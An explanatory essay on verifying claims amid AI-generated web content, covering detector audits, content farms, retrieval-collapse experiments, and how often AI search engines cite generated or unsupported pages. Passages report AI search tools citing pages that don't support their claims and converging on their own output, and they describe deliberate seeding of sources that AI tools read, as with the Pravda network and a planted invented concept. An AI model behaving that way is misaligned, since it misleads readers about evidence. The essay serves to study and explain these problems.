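One of the authors, Max Spero, runs Pangram, so independent tests of the detector matter. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students write for Wikipedia, ran years of past student work through it. Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, says in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that the detector flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release. Together with the two flags in 20,100 old web pages, this suggests that false alarms explain very little of the 9%.

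### Search results

People usually start checking a claim with a search, so the share of generated pages among search results is closer to what they will see. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 queries, using the titles of random articles from the how-to site wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly generated. At least one mostly generated site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

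The real figures are probably higher, because the results led to 59,046 sites and the researchers could classify fewer than a third of them. Their method rarely accuses a human site, with a false-positive rate of 0.12%. (One of the few it did accuse was htmlbible.com. Models have read the Bible so often that they find its sentences highly predictable, which is what the detector looks for.)

How-to questions attract content farms, which mass-produce pages for search traffic and advertising money. Someone checking a politician's quotation or a news report would probably find fewer such pages, but He and Govindan tested only how-to searches on Bing.

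A site's age was a poor guide to whether its text was generated. Two-thirds of the mostly generated sites in the Bing results existed before 2023. CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later hosted blogs on everything from the weather to tattoos. A lateral reader who looked up the address could easily find a description of its respectable former owner. Other sites kept the same owner but switched to generated text. At RAMIndustries.com, which publishes car-maintenance guides, each new guide began with stray code formatting of the kind chatbots put around their answers. Sites that switched also appear to have published much faster. The number of new pages the Internet Archive collected from them each year typically more than doubled after ChatGPT's release, while it fell by about 30% for other sites.

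He and Govindan also found that many generated sites have the same owner. Eighteen sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, paid their advertising income into one Google account. Together these sites held more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with a generated portrait. Another 32 sites ran on the same code and linked to customers of a Russian network that sells higher search rankings. A cook who found the same advice about eggs on three sites with one owner would have no reason to think they came from a single business.

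### Generated news sites in France

France has unusually good figures on both how many AI-generated pages exist and how many people read them. Journalists at Next, a French technology news site, have spent more than two years listing French-language news sites that are mostly AI-generated. The list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article that Next and Wikimédia France wrote together.

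Part of that growth may come from more thorough searching. Next's browser extension warns readers about listed sites and lets them report others, and it has received more than 5,000 reports. Next's journalists identify sites by eye, without relying on a detector score. Wikipedia volunteers checked an earlier list of about 800 sites and found no false positives.

Some sites on the list may have no readers, so Next worked with Médiamétrie, which measures French audiences, to count visitors. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) reports the results for October 2025. It covers 251 of the 8,900 sites then on the list, chosen because they had ranked among the 1,000 sites that Google's Discover feed recommended most. About 15.7 million people, or 24.5% of the French population, visited at least one of them that month. By April 2026, the share visiting the 250 most popular generated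 sites was close to 40%.

Daily visitors spent an average of 1 minute 15 seconds on the generated sites, compared with 11 minutes 14 seconds on ordinary news sites. Multiplying these times by the number of daily visitors gives the generated sites only about 1% as much reading time as news sites. By monthly visitors, however, the generated sites together would have been the eighth-largest news site in the country.

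Whether 25% or 1% is the better number depends on what the reader wants. Visitors spent 25 seconds on each page, which is too short to read a long article but long enough to see whether another site carries the same story. In 77% of cases, the previous page was on Google. The measurements don't separate people who had searched from people who had tapped a suggestion in Google Discover, and only the first group could have been checking something.

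### Generated text in Wikipedia and its footnotes

Generated news sites also reach readers through Wikipedia's footnotes. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service, Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, about 14 per site. Volunteers set aside December 2026 to start removing them. Some references may be harmless, because a site that now publishes generated articles may have had human writers when an editor cited it. But a generated article may have drawn on Wikipedia, so an editor who cites one in good faith may be using Wikipedia's own text to support Wikipedia, as the editors in the coati case did.

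Editors have also put generated text into Wikipedia articles. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human text, and found markedly more generated text in recently created pages than in pages from before the release of GPT-3.5. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education ran the detector Pangram on the 3,078 articles created in its programmes since 2022, and it flagged 178 (5.8%).

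Both counts cover only recent articles, and most Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT, so an article opened at random is much less likely to be generated. English Wikipedia now bans editors from writing articles with language models, but some generated text still gets through, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

A generated Wikipedia article may be accurate but have footnotes that are little help to a reader who follows them. Ross says current models often get the facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told Wiki Education that he found this kind of failure in every piece of student text that Pangram flagged.

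### An experiment that filled search results with generated pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens to the first page of search results as more generated pages compete for a place on it, which counts like these can't show. They did the work at NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search engine. They took 1,000 questions with human-checked answers from MS MARCO, a standard test set for search, and collected ten real web pages for each question through Google.

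For each question, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 articles, each based on a random selection of the ten real pages. Its instructions were to write like a search-marketing specialist and include distinctive keywords from those pages. The researchers added the articles to the ten real pages one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages were generated. After each addition, they ranked the pages once with BM25 and once with GPT-5-nano. BM25 is an older, widely used method that scores a page by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. GPT-5-nano also answered the question from the ten highest-ranked pages, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer was right.

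| Generated share of all pages | Generated share of top ten, BM25 | Generated share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Given ten real and ten generated pages, a ranker that favoured neither kind would put about five of each in the top ten. BM25 put nearly seven generated pages there, and GPT-5-nano put between seven and eight. A generated page was therefore about twice as likely as a real one to reach the top ten under BM25, and about three times as likely under GPT-5-nano.

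The keywords probably explain much of this. BM25 only counts words, so it can't have ranked the generated pages higher for their style, and the researchers had told the model to use words that raise a page's BM25 score. Each article could also combine several real pages and so cover the question more fully than any one of them. GPT-5-nano's stronger preference may also have come from ranking its own text, but the experiment can't separate this from the other causes.

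The answers stayed about as accurate because the generated pages were good. The judge found the right answer in 67% of them, compared with 52% of the real pages. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the share of correct answers by two or three points, so the small changes in the table mean little.

Someone who looked only at the answers would not notice the change in their sources. When generated pages made up two-thirds of the pool, eight of the top ten results were generated from the same ten original pages, and only two of those originals remained in the top ten. When half the pool was generated, over three-quarters of the pages GPT-5-nano cited were generated.

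Yu and colleagues call this retrieval collapse, by analogy with model collapse, a separate problem that Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. In model collapse, models learn from text that earlier models wrote and get worse from one generation to the next. Retrieval collapse changes which pages a search returns, and it can happen without any training, even if no model gets worse.

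### Deliberately false pages

A second test used pages meant to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote attractive articles without seeing the real pages, and a second step replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The judge still found the right answer in 38% of these articles, presumably because the replacements often left the relevant fact unchanged.

These pages did much worse in the rankings. They made up 24% of BM25's top ten when half the pool was false and 19% when two-thirds was false. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, they made up 0.1% or less. GPT-5-nano also almost never cited one in an answer, even when BM25 had ranked it in the top ten. The share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with GPT-5-nano, and chance could account for most of either drop.

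The ranker may have rejected the false pages because they matched the question badly, rather than because their facts were wrong. The model had written them without the real pages or their keywords. Yu and colleagues didn't test a more dangerous kind of page, which copies a good article, keeps its keywords and changes one number. A search engine also can't practically have a language model read every page for every query, and BM25 was the weaker filter. People who read search results themselves don't have GPT-5-nano to discard bad pages first.

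### Whether search engines favour generated text

Other laboratory studies disagree about whether rankers prefer generated text in general. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, which compare the meanings of texts and not just their words, are biased towards generated text. Generated text also outranked human text in two further studies that He and Govindan cite, one on answering questions and one on web search. They also cite research in which methods that match words showed no such preference. Yu and colleagues' results with BM25, a word-matching method, seem to contradict that, but their pages had been deliberately loaded with keywords, which can raise a page's rank under such a method whoever wrote it.

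In He and Govindan's study, Bing ranked mostly generated sites about the same as other sites. The mostly generated sites had a median rank of 12 among the top 20 results, compared with 11 for the others, and the two kinds appeared about equally often.

The laboratory and Bing results may both be right. The experiments usually compare pages on the same subject by their text alone, whereas a commercial search engine can also rank a page by who links to it. Generated text is most common on the sites with the fewest links. If generated wording raises a page's rank and a lack of links lowers it, the two effects could roughly cancel out. A generated page that gained a few links would then rank above a human one. Nobody has tested this on a live search engine. It would be worrying for checkers, because the owner of 32 sites can create those links.

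## Checking a claim with an AI search engine

A reader can also check a claim with an AI search engine, a chatbot or search feature that reads web pages and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all do this when they search. Google puts written summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary results, and according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), its 2.5 billion monthly users now see these summaries first. AI search engines find relevant pages quickly, and most of the pages they cite are respectable. But in a 2026 audit, about one in six cited pages was AI-generated, and several links under one answer can trace back to a single source that the reader never sees.

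### From the question to the answer

An AI search engine may or may not search the web. If it does, it writes a query, collects results, uses some of them, writes a summary and attaches links. Every step can introduce a shared origin between the claim and the evidence used to check it.

AI search engines give many answers without searching. For *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, researchers sent 380 requests to each of three models through their APIs, the connections that software developers use. Perplexity's Sonar always searches. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed signs of searching in 88% of requests, but GPT-5.4-mini searched in only half, and its answers without a search averaged over 1,300 characters. Of the answers from the finished products, 7.3% had no citation, compared with 19.8% of those from the APIs. In about 14,000 older conversations that Strauss, Yang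 and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Gemini fetched nothing from the web for 34% of its answers and GPT-4o for 24%.

When a model answers without searching, it draws on its training text, so a web page that agrees with the answer may not be independent of it.

When the model does search, it writes the query itself, often with words from the question. A question that repeats the special vocabulary of a false story can lead it into a data void, as the phrase "engineered famine" did to people in Aslett and colleagues' experiment. Most readers never look at the query, so they can't tell whether other words would have found better pages.

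The search returns far more pages than the answer cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in real conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 1.2 million results and its answers cited 13.3% of them. Claude cited 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. In the researchers' own tests, Grok 4.3 cited 25.5%, so the rate depends a good deal on the version and the setting. On an ordinary results page, the reader can at least see which pages don't mention a claim, but a written answer usually leaves those pages out.

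The search engine then combines the remaining pages into one summary. If they were the three pages in Lewis Arredondo's food additive example, the summary could accurately report that all three agree and link to each, with no sign that they all came from a single press release.

The links can also lead to the wrong copy. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on news articles and found invented links, as well as links to syndicated or copied versions instead of the originals (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). A reader who follows two such links may open the same article twice under different names. In the conversation data, about 5% of ChatGPT's citations were to pages that were not among its recorded search results.

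### An audit of 19,154 cited pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search engines cite generated text. They put 712 questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages that ordinary users see. People had typed 432 of these questions, 257 on health and 175 on politics, into AI search tools in spring 2025, asking, for example, whether two medicines are safe together. The other 280 came from people, mostly in France, who had used a chatbot about climate and nature in 2023. The researchers removed questions specific to countries other than the United States.

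The engines gave 2,848 answers, which cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of these. The rest were mostly PDFs, videos, images or pages that no longer existed. The researchers ran each text through Pangram's detector and counted a page as AI-generated if the detector rated it "likely" or "highly likely" AI. That came to 3,056 pages, or 16%. They left out another 283 that the detector rated only "possibly" AI.

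| Engine | Pages cited per answer | Share of cited pages that were generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's figure is probably too low. It appears to be 765 AI-generated pages divided by all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they could extract text from 73% of ChatGPT's pages, as they could overall, the share would be about 10%. ChatGPT also cites about twice as many pages as Gemini, so an average answer from either cites roughly one AI-generated page.

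Health questions had the highest share of AI-generated pages (16.3%), followed by the environment (13.3%) and politics (11.1%). The totals used to calculate these shares include pages whose text was not tested, which helps explain why the shares average less than 16%.

A reader couldn't avoid the generated pages by learning a short list of bad sites. The engines' 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia and including many government sites, held only 2.9% of the generated pages. The rest were spread over many sites, most of which the engines cited once or twice. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a notice about the use of AI and found none.

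Some flagged pages may be good evidence. Several came from PubMed Central, the US government's library of medical papers, where a flag may mean only that scientists used a model to polish their English when reporting their own data. Other flagged pages are more worrying for someone checking a claim. The site with the eighth-largest number of generated pages was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it isn't perfect. If an AI search engine draws on that site, the reader gets one model's summary of another model's summary.

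### Why 16% is a lower bound

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector, Pangram, before relying on it. It correctly identified all 200 texts that they had generated with recent models and all 200 that people had written before 2022. Then they tried it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had exposed as AI-written. It classified 33 of them (31.4%) as human-written. Another detector, GPTZero, missed about as many, but the two disagreed about 19 articles.

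If Pangram also detected only 68.6% of the generated pages among those cited, and raised no false alarms, the 16% it flagged would imply a true share of about 23% (16 / 0.686). False alarms are unlikely to change this much, since Pangram's paid detector raised hardly any in Visokay and colleagues' check.

The 23% is less certain than the 16% because it depends on all 105 test articles having been generated. The journalists had identified websites, not individual articles, and any article that a person wrote would wrongly count as a miss. All the test articles came from news and lifestyle sites, and the detector may miss more or fewer pages on medical or government sites.

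### Why other counts are higher

In September 2026 the French news site Breizh-Info reported that more than half of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were written by AI (*Intelligence artificielle. Plus de la moitié des sources citées par ChatGPT*, 2026). Breizh-Info put the claim in the conditional, which French journalists use for claims they aren't vouching for. The headline doesn't identify the study or its definition of an AI-written source, and other estimates differ so much that the definition deserves more attention than the number.

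Most of the other counts come from the marketing firms Graphite and Ahrefs. Graphite published *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* and later a study by two of its staff, Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*. Ahrefs published *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*.

| Count | Pages it covered | What counted as generated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
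| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Cited by four engines on health, politics and the environment | Rated likely or highly likely AI | 16% |
| Graphite's first study | Articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity | Rated AI-generated | 18% |
| Druck and Smith | Cited by ChatGPT, mostly for questions that compare products, people or places | Rated AI or a mixture | 38.9% in January 2026, 42.7% in June |
| Ahrefs | Cited in Google's AI Overviews | At least AI-assisted | 87.8% |

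The figures for ChatGPT alone run from 7.3% to 42.7%. The kind of question explains part of the gap. Of the 1,002 questions Druck and Smith put to ChatGPT, 843 were like "Which restaurants in San Francisco are best?", the kind for which marketers mass-produce articles. Druck and Smith also counted a page as generated when the detector classified it as written partly by a person and partly by a model. The Ahrefs definition is wider still and would include an article in which a reporter used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph.

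Someone checking a medical or political claim can expect a figure closer to the audit's 16 to 23%, and someone choosing a mattress can expect a higher one. Druck and Smith's figure rose over five months, which suggests that any of these numbers will soon be out of date.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A citation helps only if the page behind it contains the claim. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the sources in Google's summaries are mostly credible, but nearly one claim in nine has no support in the pages cited for it. The engine also picks its sources independently of Google's search ranking, so a page's rank is a poor guide to whether the summary used it. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports the result about unsupported claims for general readers.

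A claim that the cited page doesn't support may still be true, since the model may have added it from its training text and attached the closest matching link. But a reader who trusts the link will believe that someone else has published the claim, when possibly nobody has.

If each claim had an independent 8 in 9 chance of being supported, an answer with nine claims would be fully supported only about 35% of the time ((8/9)^9 ≈ 0.35). Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, in which case more than 35% of answers would be fully supported and the rest would contain more unsupported claims on average.

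Medical questions are a particular concern. *Does the Citation Matter?* points out that the one-in-nine figure comes from questions that were not medical. It also describes an audit of answers about pregnancy and baby care, in which the great majority of the AI Overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Such omissions can mislead even a reader who follows every link and finds each sentence confirmed.

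### Chat assistants with claims to check

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, came closest to testing the assistants as fact-checkers. They took 100 claims from articles by professional fact-checking organisations, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters, and reworded them so that a search wouldn't just find the original article. They gave each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six versions, three from a user who wanted to know whether the claim was true and three from a user who already believed it and wanted confirmation.

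The researchers then looked up each cited site in the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, and in lists of fact-checkers, government sites and known disinformation outlets.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources cited per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources, among those with a rating | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
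| Non-credible sources, among those with a rating | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers citing at least one fact-checking site | 89.2% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 63.0% |
| Answers citing at least one disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

These results are better than what many people find for themselves. In Aslett and colleagues' last experiment, 38% of the people who searched for information about a false article came across at least one unreliable news site. The assistants had an easier test, though, because fact-checkers had already checked every claim in it, while Aslett and colleagues' participants were checking recent news.

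Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but its answers had 20 links each, compared with six for Perplexity, so they were much more likely to include at least one non-credible source.

GPT-4o gave slightly worse sources to a user who already believed the claim than to a neutral user (2.7% non-credible against 1.8%), but the difference is small enough to be chance. Extra computation had a larger effect. In GPT-5's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, the credible share rose from 69.8% to 85.8% and the non-credible share fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the weaker figures may describe assistants that few people still use.

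The ratings have two limitations. First, the researchers left out unrated sites, so citing a new content farm, which has no rating, would not lower an assistant's score. Second, credible sites aren't necessarily independent of each other. Between 16% and 35% of the citations went to fact-checking sites, and five fact-checks of one rumour may all rely on the same expert or the same denial. This hardly matters for a rumour that somebody has already debunked, because one good fact-check is enough.

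### Models that cite their own text

An engine can also cite an article based on one of its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a model a question and the real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for it, and collected ten answers. They had the model expand one or more of the answers into articles, as a marketer might, and added the articles to the sources. Then they asked the question again, for up to 30 rounds.

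One question was who are currently the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. With the original pages, GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers. Kai Cenat was in all of them and a streamer called Squeezie was in two. In each round, the researchers replaced one original page with a generated article. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had been in half of the first answers was now in all ten, and another who had appeared often was gone.

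Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% converged, ending with nearly identical answers every time. A single generated article could cause this, because the models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even when Druck and Smith controlled for quality. Simulations without generated articles didn't converge.

This undermines the common test of asking a chatbot again to see whether its answer changes. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times from the start, different streamers remained each time. Ten matching answers within one run therefore showed only which names had happened to get into the early articles, not who the best streamers were.

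Real search engines may be much less vulnerable. In most versions of the simulation, the researchers placed the generated articles directly in front of the model, and no version included new pages written by people. They also left out factual questions, so the result applies more to opinions and recommendations than to claims that someone might check. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) notes that the simulation doesn't prove that AI search is already converging.

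### From Wikipedia to Grokipedia to ChatGPT

Grokipedia is an example of a shorter version of the loop on the real web. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025, and its model Grok writes the articles. Many of the first articles carried a notice that their text was adapted from Wikipedia. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias soon after the launch. They found that much of Grokipedia, including articles without the notice, was closely derived from Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

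In January 2026 the *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. Some questions were about pay in the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force, and the life of Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. The model didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

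This was a small test by journalists who were looking for the problem, so it can't show how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in general. But the pattern fits a data void, since thousands of pages discuss the Capitol attack and few discuss the wages of the Basij.

Suppose ChatGPT takes a fact from Grokipedia, and a reader looks it up in Wikipedia and finds the same thing. If Grokipedia took it from Wikipedia, the reader has checked Wikipedia against itself, with two AI systems in between. Citogenesis requires an editor to add a footnote, but this circularity can arise without a person doing anything. If the two encyclopedias differ, the reader learns that something is wrong, but not which of them is right.

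### The Pravda network

Some people publish web pages hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, the company whose ratings Aslett and colleagues used, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. For each story, it gave the chatbots a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false stories about a third of the time, and seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's pages. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding its stories to AI systems, which some researchers call LLM grooming.

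Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda network's sites. They argued that such references mostly come from data voids. When only Pravda sites have written about an obscure rumour, a search for it finds those sites, whether or not anyone meant chatbots to read them.

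The two sets of numbers differ largely because they come from different kinds of questions. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had pushed, and two of its three kinds of question were likely to produce a bad answer. Its figure is a reasonable guide to what can go wrong with those stories, but a poor one to how often ordinary users meet them. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network. But they had deliberately picked claims from Russian campaigns, so their results can't settle the dispute either.

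A later experiment supports the argument about data voids. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect, presumably because they had to compete with existing pages, while no page could contradict the invented concept.

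Whatever the intent behind a false story, the reader's immediate problem is much the same. Obscure false stories are the ones people most want to check, and also the ones for which an AI search engine is most likely to find only pages by the people who made them up.

### Using a chatbot for lateral reading

AI search engines are better suited to finding out who runs a site than to confirming a claim. If someone asks who is behind minimumwage.com, the engine needs to find only one good page that the site's owner didn't write, rather than several independent sources. The SourceWatch entry or the radio story that Checker A used would be enough, and the reader can open the page to check the answer.

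The engine can still rely on the wrong page. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) examined two million citations and found that the share of cited pages controlled by a brand ranged from 13.8% for Gemini to 39.3% for ChatGPT. An answer about a company may therefore repeat the company's own account of itself, which is what Historian K kept finding on Google. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), two news researchers wrote in *Politico*'s magazine in September 2026 that leading chatbots were citing partisan websites to American voters in what looked like neutral summaries.

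Caulfield, who devised the four moves, has tried to build lateral reading into chatbots. In 2025 he published long sets of instructions, including a tool called Deep Background, that people can paste into a chatbot or open as a ready-made one. The instructions tell the model to trace a claim to its origin, separate well-established points from disputed ones, and link to the evidence for each. He also advises people to treat the first answer as a starting point and ask follow-up questions, such as what evidence there is for and against the claim. Asking a chatbot to trace a claim's origin, unlike asking it for a verdict, is at least an attempt to get independent evidence. But the model still has to find the origin, and the pages that copied a story often don't mention it.

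Vykopal and colleagues measured the sources that assistants find, but a person can ignore or misread good sources. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model argued from its training text and didn't search the web. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of its claims rated 99% of them true. So a chatbot can change minds with accurate evidence, but the people in the experiment weren't checking anything themselves.

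A study by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, published the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested something closer to everyday checking by showing people news headlines with ChatGPT's opinion of each one. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average people became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. The study used an early version of ChatGPT. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so they would mislead people less often, but people would still be relying on the model's opinion unless they opened the pages themselves.

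## What a reader can do when several pages agree

When several pages agree, a reader needs to find out whether their writers learned of the claim independently. The most reliable way is to trace the claim to whoever first published it, or to an original record. If neither can be found, dates, odd mistakes and people who know the subject can help. Few educators would dispute this advice, but they disagree about whether lateral reading itself needs to change.

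### The dispute over revising lateral reading

In Caulfield's early account of lateral reading, which appears in Whatcom Community College's *Read Laterally*, readers look up a site's owner, editorial process and reputation. This original definition has little to do with counting how many pages agree.

Wineburg's example in Education Week (2023) is the International Life Sciences Institute, a research group with food companies among its backers. Someone who read its whole website would not learn that Mars left because it didn't want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021. A reader can learn this from one good news report, no matter how many AI-generated pages repeat the Institute's own account.

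Others think the method also works on chatbot answers. Despite its title, Laflen's *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts* (2026) argues that traditional teaching doesn't prepare them, because it keeps their attention on the page itself, and recommends lateral reading instead. Her technical writing students asked ChatGPT to define terms about electronic waste, then compared each definition with three to five others online. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate, but one student noticed that its definition of "end of use" fitted "end of life" better. She caught the error because the other pages didn't share it. Laflen doesn't say whether the students checked where those pages got their definitions. Texas State Library's *Information Literacy in the Age of AI Slop* (2026) advises librarians to continue their current approach.

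Caulfield writes in *SIFT for AI* that he spent two years telling audiences that "the SIFT of AI is SIFT", then gave up that position on the flight home from a conference in October 2024. In his draft *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he still sees nothing wrong with the four moves, but he wants readers to start with the claim and leave the source until later. Social media platforms demote links, so the person who passes on a story is seldom the one who reported it. Caulfield compares investigating that person to asking a mail carrier to defend a leaflet. His team counted views of Twitter posts over three days after the attack on Israel in October 2023. Posts from the six most popular news organisations had 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter had 1.6 billion.

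In *Media literacy is changing*, David Kernohan considers the four moves out of date because a chatbot's answer often hides the original source. In *Navigating media and information literacy in the age of AI*, Sundin (2025) makes a similar point about checklists, which assume a stable source with an identifiable author.

These critics mostly worry that readers no longer see where a claim came from. But even when readers open other pages, some of those pages contain generated text, including newspaper articles and pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos found AI search engines citing. Starting with the claim makes this more serious, because corroboration takes several independent pages. Caulfield's draft does end by having the reader open and check the cited pages, which is where any independent evidence would come from. He hasn't tested the draft in a classroom, and he discloses that it builds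 partly on work that Google funded in 2025.

### Four pages about a Google update

Suppose the owner of a small website loses visitors in autumn 2025 and wants to know whether Google has changed how it ranks pages. Google does this a few times a year through what it calls core updates. The owner searches and finds four pages that describe a September update called "Perspective". They are LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update*, from a marketing agency; BizStim's *Google Search Update September 2025*, written for small businesses; Yhuel's (2025) *Google's September 2025 Update*, on the site of a company that works with online publishers; and a blog post by vsury (2025), *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight*.

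| Page | New ranking factors it lists | Effects it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeadAdvisors | Expertise Depth, User Journey Completion, Fresh Perspective Value | Rankings over 40% more volatile, appearances in search results down 15% on average |
| BizStim | The same three, in the same order | The same two figures |
| Yhuel | The same three, in the same order | "Dramatic drops" for many sites |
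| vsury | Intent Satisfaction Metrics, Expertise Depth, Fresh Perspectives | Traffic down 40–60% for some companies |

If the pages were independent, a reader who began at 20% confidence could now be about 98% sure, by the earlier arithmetic. But none of the four quotes an announcement from Google, so the owner looks for one in Google's public log of ranking updates. For 2025, the log lists core updates in March and June and a spam update in August, but no core update in September. The spam update finished on 22 September, according to Google's *August 2025 spam update* (2025).

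The log isn't complete. Google announces only its larger core updates, according to Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates 2025 in review*, so a small one could have happened that month. But the four pages describe a very large one, and Search Engine Land lists core updates only in March, June and December that year.

In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, explains where such pages may have come from. She had asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field, and it told her about the "Perspective" update. She knew at once that this was wrong, because Google hasn't named a core update in years and her colleagues would have flooded her with messages about a real one. Perplexity cited two articles on agency blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-generated. She suspects that the made-up update first appeared in one AI-generated article and that other sites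 that publish automatically then repeated it.

Nobody has identified which page came first, but four writers are very unlikely to have separately come up with names like "Fresh Perspective Value", which also appears on Jazel Auto, a marketing blog for car dealers. Whether the pages were copied from one another or similar models generated the same names, the owner should count the four as one source. Google's own record contradicts that source, so the claim that seemed almost certain is almost certainly false.

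The pages were right that the spam update moved many sites up or down in September, which probably made the invented story easier to believe. A model may not have written all four pages, since a person who trusted the first could have written any of the others.

### Tracing a claim and asking who would answer for it

Tracing a claim back to its origin shows how many sources it really has and whether it changed along the way. In one of Caulfield's classes, students checked a story that eating chocolate improves memory. Google's AI search linked to a news summary, which linked to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds in cocoa, but didn't mention chocolate.

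Tracing fails when a page gives no credit, as with the newspapers that copied the invented Maurice Jarre quotation. The original may also be behind a paywall, as Caulfield thinks much good reporting now is, or the reference may be false. Librarians at Wake Forest University have students check references from ChatGPT. According to ZSR Library's *Evaluating Output in the AI Era*, about 30% were completely fake some three years ago and under 10% were in the latest semester, though many real ones still have a wrong author, volume number or identifier. Even when a reader finds the original source, it can be wrong.

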